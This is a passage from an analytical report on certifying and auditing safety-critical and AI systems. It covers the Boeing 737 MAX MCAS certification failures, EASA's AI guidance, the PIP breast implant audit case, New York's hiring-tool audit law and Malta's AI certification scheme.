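This answers the objection for types of device with demanding special controls, but not for the devices in the recall study that reached the market with no reported clinical validation. For these, Lee and colleagues propose either a prospective test before clearance or a clearance that lapses unless the maker supplies confirming data. The second option would add an expiry date to the 510(k) route, as TÜV AUSTRIA's certificate and the EU's certificates already have.

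## Aircraft software and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has the oldest mature scheme for grading software by the harm it could do. RTCA, a US standards body, published the first version of its DO-178 standard in 1982 and the current version, DO-178C, in 2011. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, accepts DO-178C as a way of showing that software is fit for an airliner. The FAA's approval of a design is called a type certificate, but it works as a licence because airlines may not fly an unapproved design.

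Airliners have a very good safety record overall. Over five years, about one in every 2.5 to 3 million flights worldwide ended in a fatal crash, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). For that study, specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities investigated how the FAA came to approve a flight-control function that contributed to two crashes within five months.

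### From failure condition to software level

In a functional hazard assessment, engineers take each of the aircraft's functions, such as moving the tail, and ask what would happen if it failed or acted when it shouldn't. Each such event is called a failure condition. Its severity class determines how rare it must be and how strict the requirements are for software that could cause it.

| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest average rate per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Independent checks |
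|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Loss of the aircraft, usually with many deaths | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 | 30 |
| Hazardous | Large loss of safety margin; serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
| Major | Harder to control; less backup equipment; more work for the crew | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
| Minor | Slight extra work or inconvenience | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 2 |
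| No effect | None on safety | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |

An objective is a result that the developer must demonstrate, for example that the tests cover every requirement. The number of objectives rises most between levels D and C. Level A has two more than level B, but someone other than the author must check 30 objectives at level A, compared with 18 at level B. That person may be a colleague in the same company, so these checks are less independent than a third-party audit.

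Testing also becomes more thorough. Suppose a program should move the tail only if a sensor reading is high, the wing flaps are up and the autopilot is off.

| Test | Reading high | Flaps up | Autopilot off | Correct result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Tail moves |
| 2 | No | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| 3 | Yes | No | Yes | Nothing |
| 4 | Yes | Yes | No | Nothing |

At level C, the tests must run every statement in the code, and test 1 is enough for that. At level B, they must also make the decision come out both ways, which takes test 1 and any one of the others. Level A requires all four, because the tests must show that each condition can change the result by itself. But these tests check the program only against its written requirements. If the requirements don't cover a broken sensor, the program can pass every test and still move the tail at the wrong time.

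The limit of one in a billion comes from a rough calculation. Accident records suggested about one serious accident per million flight hours, with about 10% of these due to failures in the aircraft's systems. Engineers wanted new designs to do no worse, and assumed that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failure conditions:

(1 / 1,000,000) × 10% ÷ 100 = 1 / 1,000,000,000

Engineers can estimate the failure rate of a valve or a sensor from service records. They have no such figure for software, because nobody can run enough tests to measure failures this rare. DO-178C therefore relies on its objectives instead of setting a failure rate.

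FAA guidance, quoted in the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), also says that the failure of a single component should not cause a catastrophic condition. This rule applies whatever the estimated rates are, and for the 737 MAX it mattered more than the number of software objectives.

### A function that relied on one sensor

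The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. The MAX, its fourth generation, has larger engines that tend to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If this angle gets too large, the wing stalls, or loses lift. Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that turns the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface on the tail, to bring the nose down. MCAS is conventional software, with no learned model.

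MCAS acts when the angle-of-attack reading is high, the flaps are up and the autopilot is off, which are the three conditions in the test example. Pilots can stop it with switches on the control wheel, but it starts again five seconds later if the reading stays high. The aircraft has two angle-of-attack sensors, but in the original design MCAS used only one on each flight and didn't compare its reading with the other's.

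On 29 October 2018, the left sensor on Lion Air flight 610 read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in about the last six minutes, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea. On 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 read about 59 degrees too high, and that aircraft crashed six minutes after take-off. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people, 346 in all. The sensor readings come from *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board.

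The Lion Air aircraft had the same fault on its previous flight. The crew on that flight cut power to the stabiliser motor and landed safely. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit had recognised the problem.

### The first failure: the tier

Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation in normal flight as "major", two classes below catastrophic. AirInsight quotes the Indonesian investigators as saying that this rating meant Boeing didn't have to carry out the detailed failure analyses required for hazardous and catastrophic conditions. The rating also didn't require a second sensor.

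The rating depended on how quickly pilots would respond. Boeing assumed that they would notice the movement, correct it at once and follow a procedure they had memorised. FAA guidance for test flights allows one second to recognise a fault and three to react. MCAS turned the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second, so in four seconds it would move

0.27 × 4 = 1.08 degrees

which Boeing thought a pilot could easily overcome. In the final design, a pilot who took ten seconds would face the full 2.5 degrees that MCAS could command at one time. In a simulator session in 2012, one of Boeing's own test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the result catastrophic. The House committee found that Boeing had repeatedly recorded this result in internal documents but never told the FAA, because no rule specifically required it to.

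A severity scale is attractive because the assessor doesn't have to estimate how reliable the system is, but the severity rating for the 737 MAX software included an estimate of how reliable the pilots were. There was little evidence for that estimate. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no studies that supported the pilot reaction times the FAA used, and cited NASA research in which airline pilots took substantially longer, even when they were expecting the event.

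According to the NTSB, Boeing's simulator tests reproduced the movement of the stabiliser but not the sensor fault behind it, so they left out the fault's other effects. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also made the control column shake, as it does to warn of a stall, and set off alerts that the speed and altitude readings disagreed. Pilots had to work out which of several problems to deal with first.

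Boeing analysed only the worst combination of sensor failures, in which one sensor stopped working and the other gave a false reading. It had already classed that combination as catastrophic, so it didn't update the analysis when it added MCAS, and therefore never properly examined the simpler case of one false reading. The worst case may be a sensible basis for choosing a tier, as at TÜV AUSTRIA, but engineers also have to examine less extreme failures, which may be much more likely.

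The handling of probabilities raised another doubt. Outside the normal range of flight, Boeing rated the MCAS failure as hazardous, which has a limit of one in 10 million. To meet it, Boeing counted the chance that the aircraft would be flying in that range at all, which it put at one in 1,000:

(1 / 1,000) × (1 / 10,000) = 1 / 10,000,000

The system itself could therefore fail 1,000 times as often as the limit seems to allow. The review's specialists objected that the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests, not for meeting a safety limit.

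If Boeing had rated the condition catastrophic, the rule against single failures would have prohibited reliance on one sensor. Requiring the software to meet more objectives would probably have made little difference, since it responded to a high reading as its designers intended. Boeing had already designed a safer version of MCAS for a military tanker, which used two sensors, moved the stabiliser only once per activation, and let pilots override it by pulling back on the control column.

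### The second failure: the change

MCAS originally operated only at high speeds and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the aircraft handled poorly close to a stall at low speed, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees.

On the day Boeing managers approved the MCAS redesign, the company's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA for permission to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed didn't know about the redesign, and the House committee could not establish whether the technical pilot did.

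Version C of Boeing's MCAS requirements covered only high speeds, version D added low speeds, and the FAA certified version E. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of MCAS after version C. Boeing regarded high speed as the critical case, so it concluded that adding low speeds didn't require revising the analysis.

Boeing did recheck the rating itself after the March 2016 change. According to a footnote in the NTSB report, pilots assessed the revised function in a motion simulator, and the rating stayed the same. If Boeing had repeated the whole analysis with the same assumptions about pilots, it could well have reached the same rating again. A rule requiring a new assessment after every major change might therefore not have been enough, because the assessors also needed to question those assumptions.

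The FAA's rules for modified aircraft made the problem harder to see. A maker that modifies an approved design generally has to reassess only the parts it changes and the parts affected by those changes. The angle-of-attack sensors were the same as on the previous 737, and MCAS did not affect them, so the rules did not require Boeing to reassess them. But MCAS relied on their readings, and a false reading that had once been mainly a nuisance could now cause it to push the nose down. The review recommended that makers also assess the parts that can affect the changed ones.

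The same gap could appear in AI certification. Suppose the factory connects its robot arm to a camera it has used for years to count parts. The camera hasn't changed, but a dirty lens that used to cause a counting error could now put a worker's hand at risk. A re-assessment that covered only the new software would miss this.

### The third failure: who checked

The FAA lets approved companies make some certification decisions on its behalf, through a programme called Organization Designation Authorization. The employees who make these decisions work for the manufacturer but are supposed to act for the FAA. Most aviation authorities delegate some work, because manufacturers have expertise that a regulator would struggle to match.

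At Boeing, about 1,500 people worked in this organisation. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, and was responsible for all of Boeing's airliner programmes. The FAA initially delegated about 40% of the certification plans for the MAX, but by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%.

The FAA at first kept responsibility for approving some safety documents, including those most relevant to MCAS. In December 2016 it accepted the safety analysis of the stabiliser and delegated approval to Boeing. In January 2017 it rejected another safety analysis because some information needed correcting, and delegated approval of the corrected version to Boeing too. The FAA certified the aircraft in March 2017.

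Delegation gave Boeing's employees conflicting loyalties. In 2013, a group at the company discussed how to describe MCAS. The group warned in its minutes that if Boeing stressed that MCAS was a new function, "there may be greater certification and training impact". It proposed describing MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system called Speed Trim, and an employee authorised to act for the FAA agreed. Boeing told the House committee that the group had decided to keep the name MCAS. The committee replied that, according to the minutes, the group had also approved the Speed Trim wording for outsiders.

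In December 2015, a Boeing engineer who was also authorised to act for the FAA asked whether a single sensor failure could make MCAS malfunction. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found signs of undue pressure on employees in this dual role. It also found that Boeing's procedures required them to try to settle problems internally before taking them to the FAA's experts.

According to the review, delegation itself is safe with enough oversight, but closer FAA involvement with MCAS would probably have led to a safer design. That seems likely, but not certain. The assumptions about pilots came from the FAA's own guidance, so an FAA engineer might have accepted the rating as well.

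### What Boeing and the FAA said

Boeing told the House committee that it had informed the FAA "on numerous occasions" that MCAS now worked at low speeds, and that FAA staff had seen it in flight tests. Courthouse News reports that, according to the Transportation Department's inspector general, FAA staff involved in flight tests did know about the change. But the FAA's certification engineers and the people who decided on pilot training, who needed this information to judge the risk, said they did not. The inspector general also found that Boeing had failed to submit certification documents on the changes, according to AIN's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

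Boeing said that its experts and pilots had considered the risk of repeated activation and concluded that a crew could manage it with familiar techniques. Its chief executive at the time defended leaving MCAS out of the manual, arguing that pilots needed to know how to fly the aircraft, not the details of each system. After the crashes, Boeing accepted that pilots wanted more information and agreed to provide it.

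In its draft review after the first crash, the FAA found gaps in what Boeing had told it about MCAS, but no "noncompliances". In its later account of the aircraft's return to service, the FAA (2022) listed several safety issues, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor, its repeated commands, and how much control it had over the stabiliser.

Politicians drew different conclusions from the apparent compliance. In Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), two senior Republicans on the House committee said the FAA had followed its process, and that it and Boeing now had to re-examine their assumptions. The committee's report, which Democratic staff wrote, concluded that if a compliant aircraft could crash twice in five months, the regulatory system was flawed. Both sides accepted, however, that following the process was not enough.

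### The 2020 reform

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. The Senate Commerce Committee says its own investigation drew on whistleblowers from the FAA and the industry. The Act addresses all three failures, some more fully than others.

- **Assumptions behind the tier.** For critical design features, the FAA may not delegate the review of a safety assessment until it has itself checked the assumptions about how people will behave.
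- **Changes.** Makers must tell the FAA about any system that can alter the flight path or speed without a command from the crew, including how it can fail. They must also report later changes that materially alter what they have submitted.
- **Delegation.** The FAA must approve the individual employees who act for it and give them advisers. Managers who interfere with their work face penalties.

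The first provision is the most valuable, because it requires someone outside the company to examine the assumption behind the MCAS rating. The Act kept delegation, so the conflict of loyalties remains. In February 2024, an expert panel required by the Act reported that Boeing's reorganisation had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against employees doing delegated work but had not removed them.

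### Extending the scheme to machine learning

Learned models don't fit DO-178C well. A developer must be able to trace each piece of code back to a requirement, but a neural network's code is mostly repeated multiplication and addition, and none of its trained numbers corresponds to a requirement. The test rules are also much less useful for a neural network, because a single photograph can run nearly every line of the code. A developer could satisfy these rules and learn almost nothing about whether the network recognises a runway in fog.

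The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has responded with a second scale, based on how much authority people keep. Developers have to consider both this scale and the severity of a failure.

| EASA level | Role of the AI | Authority of the human user |
|---|---|---|
| 1A | Helps people to see or interpret information, for example by marking a runway on a screen | Full |
| 1B | Helps people to decide, for example by suggesting airports for a diversion | Full |
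| 2A | Carries out tasks as directed, while a person monitors it | Full |
| 2B | Works with a person towards a shared goal and can make some decisions | Partial |
| 3A | Decides and acts, with a person able to step in when necessary | Limited |
| 3B | Decides and acts without human supervision | None |

The scale distinguishes between programs that severity alone does not. A program that suggests a diversion airport may have the same worst outcome as one that flies there by itself, but a pilot has a better chance of catching the first program's mistake.

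But MCAS shows the danger of relying too heavily on this distinction. Pilots could override it at any time, yet two of the three crews who faced the fault lost control. People's authority matters only if they can use it in the time they have, and a developer who wants a lower level has a reason to be optimistic about that. EASA would have to ask for evidence from realistic tests, with all the alarms a real fault would set off.

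EASA published its guidance on levels 1 and 2 in March 2024. Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists a further edition for the period to 2027, along with work on more advanced automation. On 10 November 2025, EASA published its first proposed formal rules for consultation, according to the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025).

The proposal sets out general specifications for trustworthy AI, based on the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. These requirements would apply through aviation law, just as those for machinery would apply through machinery law. EASA hopes to use the same framework later in parts of aviation that the Act doesn't cover. According to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025), the proposal covers levels 1 and 2, and EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to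 adapt the general framework to each area of aviation.

The technical detail is to come from a standard called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE, the European aviation standards body, and SAE International, its American partner, set up a joint committee for it in 2019. The committee's approach resembles TÜV AUSTRIA's in using a defined application domain, representative data and a separate test set. The standard's first edition covers models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they go into service.

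In August 2025 the committee opened a draft for comment until mid-September, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) were then aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. It is unclear whether they met that date, or whether EASA's second proposal arrived on time. The working group's page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, lists a June 2027 target for supporting information and for a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning. Until the rules and the standard are final, a manufacturer that wants to put a learned model in an aircraft has to agree with the regulator case by case on what evidence will be enough.

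## How auditors performed: PIP breast implants, New York's hiring-tool law and Malta's scheme

Boeing's own employees made many of the certification decisions, but Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of breast implants, had an outside auditor, the German testing company TÜV Rheinland (a separate company from TÜV AUSTRIA). As PIP's notified body, TÜV Rheinland had to approve the implants before PIP could sell them in the EU. It kept approving them for more than seven years while PIP filled many of them with an unauthorised industrial silicone gel.

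### What TÜV Rheinland checked at PIP

TÜV Rheinland approved PIP's quality system in October 1997 and later renewed it three times. In 2003 the EU moved breast implants into class III, its highest class for medical devices, so PIP also had to submit the implant's design for examination. The Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), a ruling by France's highest civil court, records that PIP applied on 25 February 2004 and received a design certificate 19 days later. The design file named a medical gel from the supplier Nusil, but according to a criminal investigation, PIP had been using another gel since October 2002, so the file examined under the higher class described an implant that PIP often wasn't making.

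According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017*, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times between 1998 and 2008, announced every visit in advance, and never inspected business records or ordered an inspection of the implants. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses PIP* counts 13 checks from October 1997 to January 2010, none of which found a breach of the rules.

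The French ruling gives a different account of the records. It says the auditors did check PIP's purchasing department at audits between November 2004 and February 2009, and that auditors told investigators the supply of raw materials was one of the first things to verify. This account is probably more reliable because it draws on the criminal investigation, whereas the German case behind the EU judgment depended on what one patient could submit.

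In 2004, PIP bought none of the approved gel but made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. Assuming 300 grams per implant, they would have required about six tonnes. PIP deleted its purchases of the industrial gel from its computer records but didn't invent purchases of the approved gel, so an auditor could have noticed the gap by comparing the amount of approved gel bought with the number of implants made. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen write in *The Liability of Notified Bodies under the EU's New Approach* that PIP also falsified invoices to hide the shortfall, but in the later French ruling, the court accepted that the purchasing records for the approved gel were genuine.

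TÜV Rheinland argued in court that the comparison was harder than it looked. PIP bought many raw materials, including other Nusil products, and made several kinds of implant. An auditor would have had to separate the orders for this gel from the rest and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. The company also argued that it had no reason for suspicion, because PIP's implants ruptured about as often as other makers' until late 2009. This is a fair defence for missing a small shortfall, but an auditor should at least ask how much stock a firm has when it orders none of its main ingredient for a year.

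PIP's employees hid the industrial gel only when they knew an audit was coming. The French courts concluded that an unannounced visit would have exposed the fraud, and that Nusil could have confirmed it by telling the auditors how much gel it had delivered. Inspectors from the French health products agency discovered the fraud in March 2010. PIP went into liquidation the same month, and a court later convicted its managers of fraud.

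### When an auditor has to look harder

Elisabeth Schmitt, a patient in Germany, received PIP implants in December 2008 and had them removed in 2012. She sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000, arguing that it would have discovered the fraud if it had checked delivery notes and invoices. Germany's Federal Court of Justice asked the EU court what European law required of a notified body.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in February 2017, in case C-219/15, that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. But they had to take all necessary steps if there was evidence that a device might not comply. The judges reasoned that a notified body couldn't do its job if it were free to ignore such evidence. They also held that notified bodies' work was meant to protect patients, but that national law determined when patients could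 claim compensation.

This rule requires auditors to look closely only after they see evidence of a problem, but they often can't find that evidence without looking closely. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen doubt that announced inspections alone could uncover a fraud like PIP's. They add that certification isn't designed to detect fraud and depends largely on firms being willing to follow the rules.

National courts reached opposite conclusions about TÜV Rheinland:

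| Date | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| November 2013 | Commercial court, Toulon | Liable; about €3,000 in interim damages per patient |
| July 2015 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence | Not liable |
| June 2017 | Federal Court of Justice, Germany | Breached no duty to Schmitt |
| October 2018 | Cour de cassation | Overturned the 2015 decision |
| February 2021 | Appeal court, Aix-en-Provence, in a second group of cases | Liable |
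| May 2023 | Cour de cassation, on the second group | Confirmed the fault; sent the damages back to an appeal court in Lyon |

The German court found that, on Schmitt's evidence, TÜV Rheinland neither knew nor should have known about the fraud before her operation. The French judges, however, treated the missing gel purchases as the kind of evidence the EU court had in mind. They reasoned that the auditors had been in the purchasing department, so they should have noticed the gap in November 2004 and then made an unannounced visit. On this reading, auditors have a duty to investigate what a competent auditor would have noticed, even if they missed it themselves.

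The 2023 ruling overturned the damages because the appeal court had contradicted itself. The appeal court had held TÜV Rheinland responsible for implants certified from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the auditors could not have noticed it until 2004. Women who received their implants before then may therefore get nothing from the certifier.

The sums are large for a certification firm. In its press release *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021), the Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence says it admitted claims from 13,456 women and upheld provisional payments of €3,000 each, about €40 million in total. It rejected 6,205 other claims because the documents didn't prove that the women had the certified model. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reports that 13 women in a separate case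 were awarded an average of €16,555. If all 13,456 women received that much, the total would be about €223 million.

### Unannounced visits, and the plan to limit them

The EU wrote the missing checks into Regulation 2017/745, its current medical device law. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, a notified body must now visit the manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and take samples of certified products to compare with the design file. It must also check that the quantity of raw materials matches the number of finished products.

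PIP's fraud lasted almost seven and a half years, so this rule would have led to at least one surprise visit during that time. But if the visit had come only in the fifth year, PIP would already have sold many thousands of implants. A yearly comparison of gel and implants could have revealed the fraud much sooner and would have cost less than a visit.

Auditors of AI systems can make similar comparisons. Suppose the developer of the scratch sorter says that two people labelled each of 50,000 photographs. That is 100,000 labels, or about 556 hours of work at 20 seconds per label. If the developer paid for only 100 hours of labelling, the auditor should doubt the claim, however well written the procedure is. The auditor could also copy the model running in the factory and check that it is the one they tested, which would be the equivalent of sampling an implant.

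In December 2025 the European Commission proposed relaxing the rules for medical devices. Notified bodies would make unannounced visits only "for-cause", audit less often and do more of the work remotely, according to *European Commission issues proposal to simplify medical devices regulations* (2025) by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The Commission could also issue detailed rules on how they conduct unannounced visits and sample tests, according to Osborne Clarke. Certificates now last at most five years. Under the proposal they would generally have no expiry date, but periodic reviews would continue, according to the UK government's *Explanatory Memorandum*.

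Limiting surprise visits to cases with a specific cause would largely restore the 2017 position, when auditors needed evidence before a visit. TÜV-Verband's *Medizinprodukte*, a July 2026 press release from the association of German TÜV companies, reports that notified bodies have protested in an open letter. They warn that many defects would come to light only after someone became suspicious or got hurt. The notified bodies have an interest in the outcome, because the release also says the changes threaten their finances, but the PIP case supports their position on surprise visits.

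### New York's audits of hiring tools

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers employers that use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote. They must have an independent auditor test the tool for racial and sex bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants that they use such a tool. PIP couldn't legally sell its implants without an auditor, but in practice New York's employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them.

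The main figure in an audit is the impact ratio:

impact ratio = selection rate of a group / selection rate of the most selected group

Suppose the software that ranks job applicants selects 200 of 1,000 men and 150 of 1,000 women. The selection rates are 20% and 15%, so the impact ratio for women is 0.75. In American discrimination cases, a ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and go on using the software. The auditor therefore only reports the ratio and does not certify the software. The ratio may not describe the employer's own applicants, because the city's rules sometimes allow auditors to use data from other employers or test data.

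Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students check 391 employers for the documents required by New York's hiring-tool law. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to applicants from 13 (3.3%). An outsider can't tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law, because some may not have used automated tools and others may have concluded that the law didn't cover theirs.

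The second explanation is plausible because the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it override conclusions from other factors. If a recruiter reads the ranked list, looks at the applications and then decides, the employer can argue that the score was one factor among several. The same software could need an audit at one firm and not at another, depending on how each firm describes its recruiters' work. The EU AI Act also lets providers judge whether an exemption applies, but they must record their reasons and register the system. New York requires neither, so an employer that has wrongly exempted itself looks the same as one that uses no software.

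This discretion also makes the published results less informative, because an employer can commission an audit, see a bad result, and only then ask its lawyers whether the law applies. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the audits reported ratios above 0.8, and suggested that employers' discretion may be part of the reason. Suppose 100 employers use such tools and 70 have good ratios. If all 70 publish but only 3 of the other 30 do, the public sees 73 reports, 96% of them favourable, although the true share is 70%.

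A later search found more reports. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) analysed all 116 public bias audits they knew of from July 2023 to early November 2024, and report extensive difficulty even identifying them. If specialist researchers struggle to find the audits, few job applicants will find them.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. New York State's Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed its work from July 2023 to June 2025 and judged the enforcement "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) lists poor handling of complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews among the reasons. The department found one breach when it checked 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential breaches at the same companies.

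The department had particular trouble with employers that neither disclosed their use of AI nor published an audit, according to the Comptroller's newsletter, which the blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025) reposted. These employers were the most likely to be breaking the law and the hardest to find. The department couldn't rely on complaints to expose them, because applicants often don't know that software has screened them.

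The department has promised to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, according to DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) also orders a study of how such tools affect employees. Illinois's human rights law, by contrast, has since January 2026 prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it, as the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) explains. The prohibition applies whether or not anyone commissions an audit, but enforcing it still depends on someone discovering the discrimination.

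### Malta's state certificate

In Malta, the state issued the certificates. According to Chambers (2025), a guide for lawyers, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority launched what it called the world's first national AI certification programme in 2019. The scheme was voluntary and extended an earlier one for "innovative technology arrangements", a legal category Malta had created with blockchain software in mind.

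In Malta's scheme, the applicant described its system in a document called a blueprint and hired an auditor from the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's register. The auditor worked from the authority's *AI-ITA Systems Audit Control Objectives* (2019), the scheme's equivalent of an audit catalogue. One audit checked whether the system worked as described, and a later one checked it in live operation. The second audit could show that the developer's staff didn't follow the written procedures, or that a model did well in tests but badly in use.

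A certificate lasted two years, and each material change required a new audit. The Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *AI Innovative Technology Arrangement Guidelines* (2019) require the authority's prior approval for some changes and only a notification for others.

According to the advisory firm CSB Group, Malta's authority also proposed a stricter tier, the "Enhanced Systems Audit", which would be compulsory for safety-critical systems and for areas where another regulator wanted additional security. Auditors would have needed separate recognition to carry it out. This is a sensible use of tiers, because an auditor who can judge a chatbot may not be competent to judge a robot arm. Most of the other schemes raise the requirements for systems at higher tiers but include little about the auditors.

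Under the general technology scheme, applicants paid €5,000 in processing fees and €40,000 for each two-year certificate, according to the law firm Gonzi's *Voluntary Certification*. The auditor's fee was extra. If AI applicants paid the same, the authority's fees alone would have been 26% of the value of the €170,000 system that the European Commission used for its cost estimates. The certificate was probably hard to sell at that price, because it came from a small country and no customer or law elsewhere required it.

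There appears to be no public count of the AI certificates issued, and it is unclear whether any system ever received one. The authority approved the firm Fact Technologies as its fifth auditor (Malta Digital Innovation Authority). In 2022 it issued guidelines for a separate programme, the "Technology Assurance Sandbox". The OECD's *AI Certification Programme* (2025), an entry in a database of national AI policies, still listed the scheme in July 2025, but Chambers describes it in the past tense and compares it to the EU AI Act, which now covers similar matters and is legally binding. Malta's rules were more careful than New York's in several respects, but without results they are not evidence that such audits work.

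### Who pays the auditor and who can overrule it

In all three schemes, the audited party chose and paid the auditor, or could rely on one its supplier had paid. The schemes differed more in what the auditor saw and who could withdraw approval.

| | PIP | New York | Malta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses and pays the auditor | Manufacturer | Employer or the tool's vendor | Applicant, from a state register |
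| What the auditor examines | Quality system and design file; more if it asks | Selection rates by race and sex | Blueprint and system, then live operation |
| Who can withdraw approval | Notified body | Nobody, since there is no approval | State authority |

A certifier that fails a client may lose the client to a competitor. One that passes a bad product loses money only if somebody discovers the fault and a court then blames the certifier. Suppose a client pays €50,000 a year, one client in 1,000 is hiding something as serious as PIP's fraud, and the damages would be €200 million. If courts blame the certifier half the time, leniency has an expected cost of

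€200,000,000 × 1/1,000 × 1/2 = €100,000 per client

which is more than the fee. If courts do so only one time in ten, the cost falls to €20,000, and a firm that cared only about money would keep the client happy. The figures are invented, but they show why the disagreement between the German and French courts matters. Liability is also slow. The Cour de cassation confirmed TÜV Rheinland's fault 13 years after the fraud came to light, by which time the auditors concerned may well have changed jobs or retired.

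There is no sign that TÜV Rheinland knowingly overlooked the fraud. Commercial pressure can still weaken an audit, because an auditor who wants to keep a client has little reason to ask an awkward question that no rule requires. The Cour de cassation also held TÜV Rheinland's French sister company liable because it had taken part in the audits as a subcontractor, so related companies within a certifier can't easily avoid responsibility by blaming one another.

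Malta's scheme reduced one part of the problem. Auditors wrote the reports, but the authority, which didn't depend on any single client, decided whether to grant certificates and could withdraw them. However, the Malta Digital Innovation Authority's *Systems Auditor Certificate* states that applicants could engage any registered auditor. Applicants still had a reason to choose a lenient one. An authority could prevent them from doing so by assigning auditors and paying them from a common fund.

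In New York, the law penalises employers but not auditors. The city's rules exclude auditors who helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or who have a financial interest in the employer or vendor. But they don't require accreditation or any particular training, so an incompetent auditor with no such ties would qualify.

### What the standards for certifiers require

Accreditation is supposed to provide the competence and independence that New York's rules do not ensure. Under ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for product certifiers, a certifier may not design, make or sell the products it certifies, or advise its clients on them. The person who decides on a certificate must not have carried out the evaluation. The certifier also needs a way for outside parties to oversee its impartiality, often a committee that no single interest dominates.

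The ban on advice would affect a business like TÜV AUSTRIA's, which sells preparation for its own certificate. An accredited certifier could not both advise a client and certify it. A separate company in the same group can still give advice, as long as the certifier shows that this doesn't compromise its decisions.

ISO/IEC 17065 requires a certifier to define the competence each job demands, train its staff, formally authorise them and monitor their work. It doesn't specify what an auditor of machine-learning software needs to know, because it covers products as different as toys and cement. ISO/IEC 42006 is more specific for audits of AI management systems. It requires audit teams to understand AI technology and its risks, and it has rules for calculating how much time an audit needs. Without those rules, a certifier could win clients by offering the shortest audit. But ISO/IEC 42006 covers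 only audits of an organisation, not tests of a model.

Better-qualified auditors would not necessarily have exposed PIP. PIP's auditors knew they should check raw materials, and they visited the right department. In its defence, TÜV Rheinland argued that professional standards, including the 2006 edition of ISO/IEC 17021 (the predecessor of the standard that ISO/IEC 42006 supplements), required only periodic audits and spot checks unless the auditor knew of signs of a problem. The French judges still found TÜV Rheinland at fault.

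Neither ISO/IEC 17065 nor ISO/IEC 42006 sets a minimum number of unannounced visits or requires auditors to compare a client's records with an outside source, such as a supplier. Both let the client choose and pay the certifier. A scheme can add stricter rules, as the EU did for medical devices, but then a buyer has to read the scheme to find out what the accreditation is worth.

ISO/IEC 17065 also requires certifiers to cover their liabilities with insurance or reserves, but doesn't specify who they are liable to. The EU directive on medical devices had a similar insurance requirement, and the Court of Justice of the European Union held that it gave patients no right to compensation. Someone injured by a certified system therefore has to rely on national law, under which Schmitt received nothing from TÜV Rheinland, while thousands of claimants in France won provisional payments.

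## Auditing the developers of the most capable AI models

The auditors of PIP's implants and New York's hiring tools knew what each product was for, but the most capable AI models have no single purpose. One model can look for scratches in photographs, rank job applicants and write software, often for different customers. This makes it harder to assign a tier based on intended use, as TÜV AUSTRIA and the EU AI Act do.

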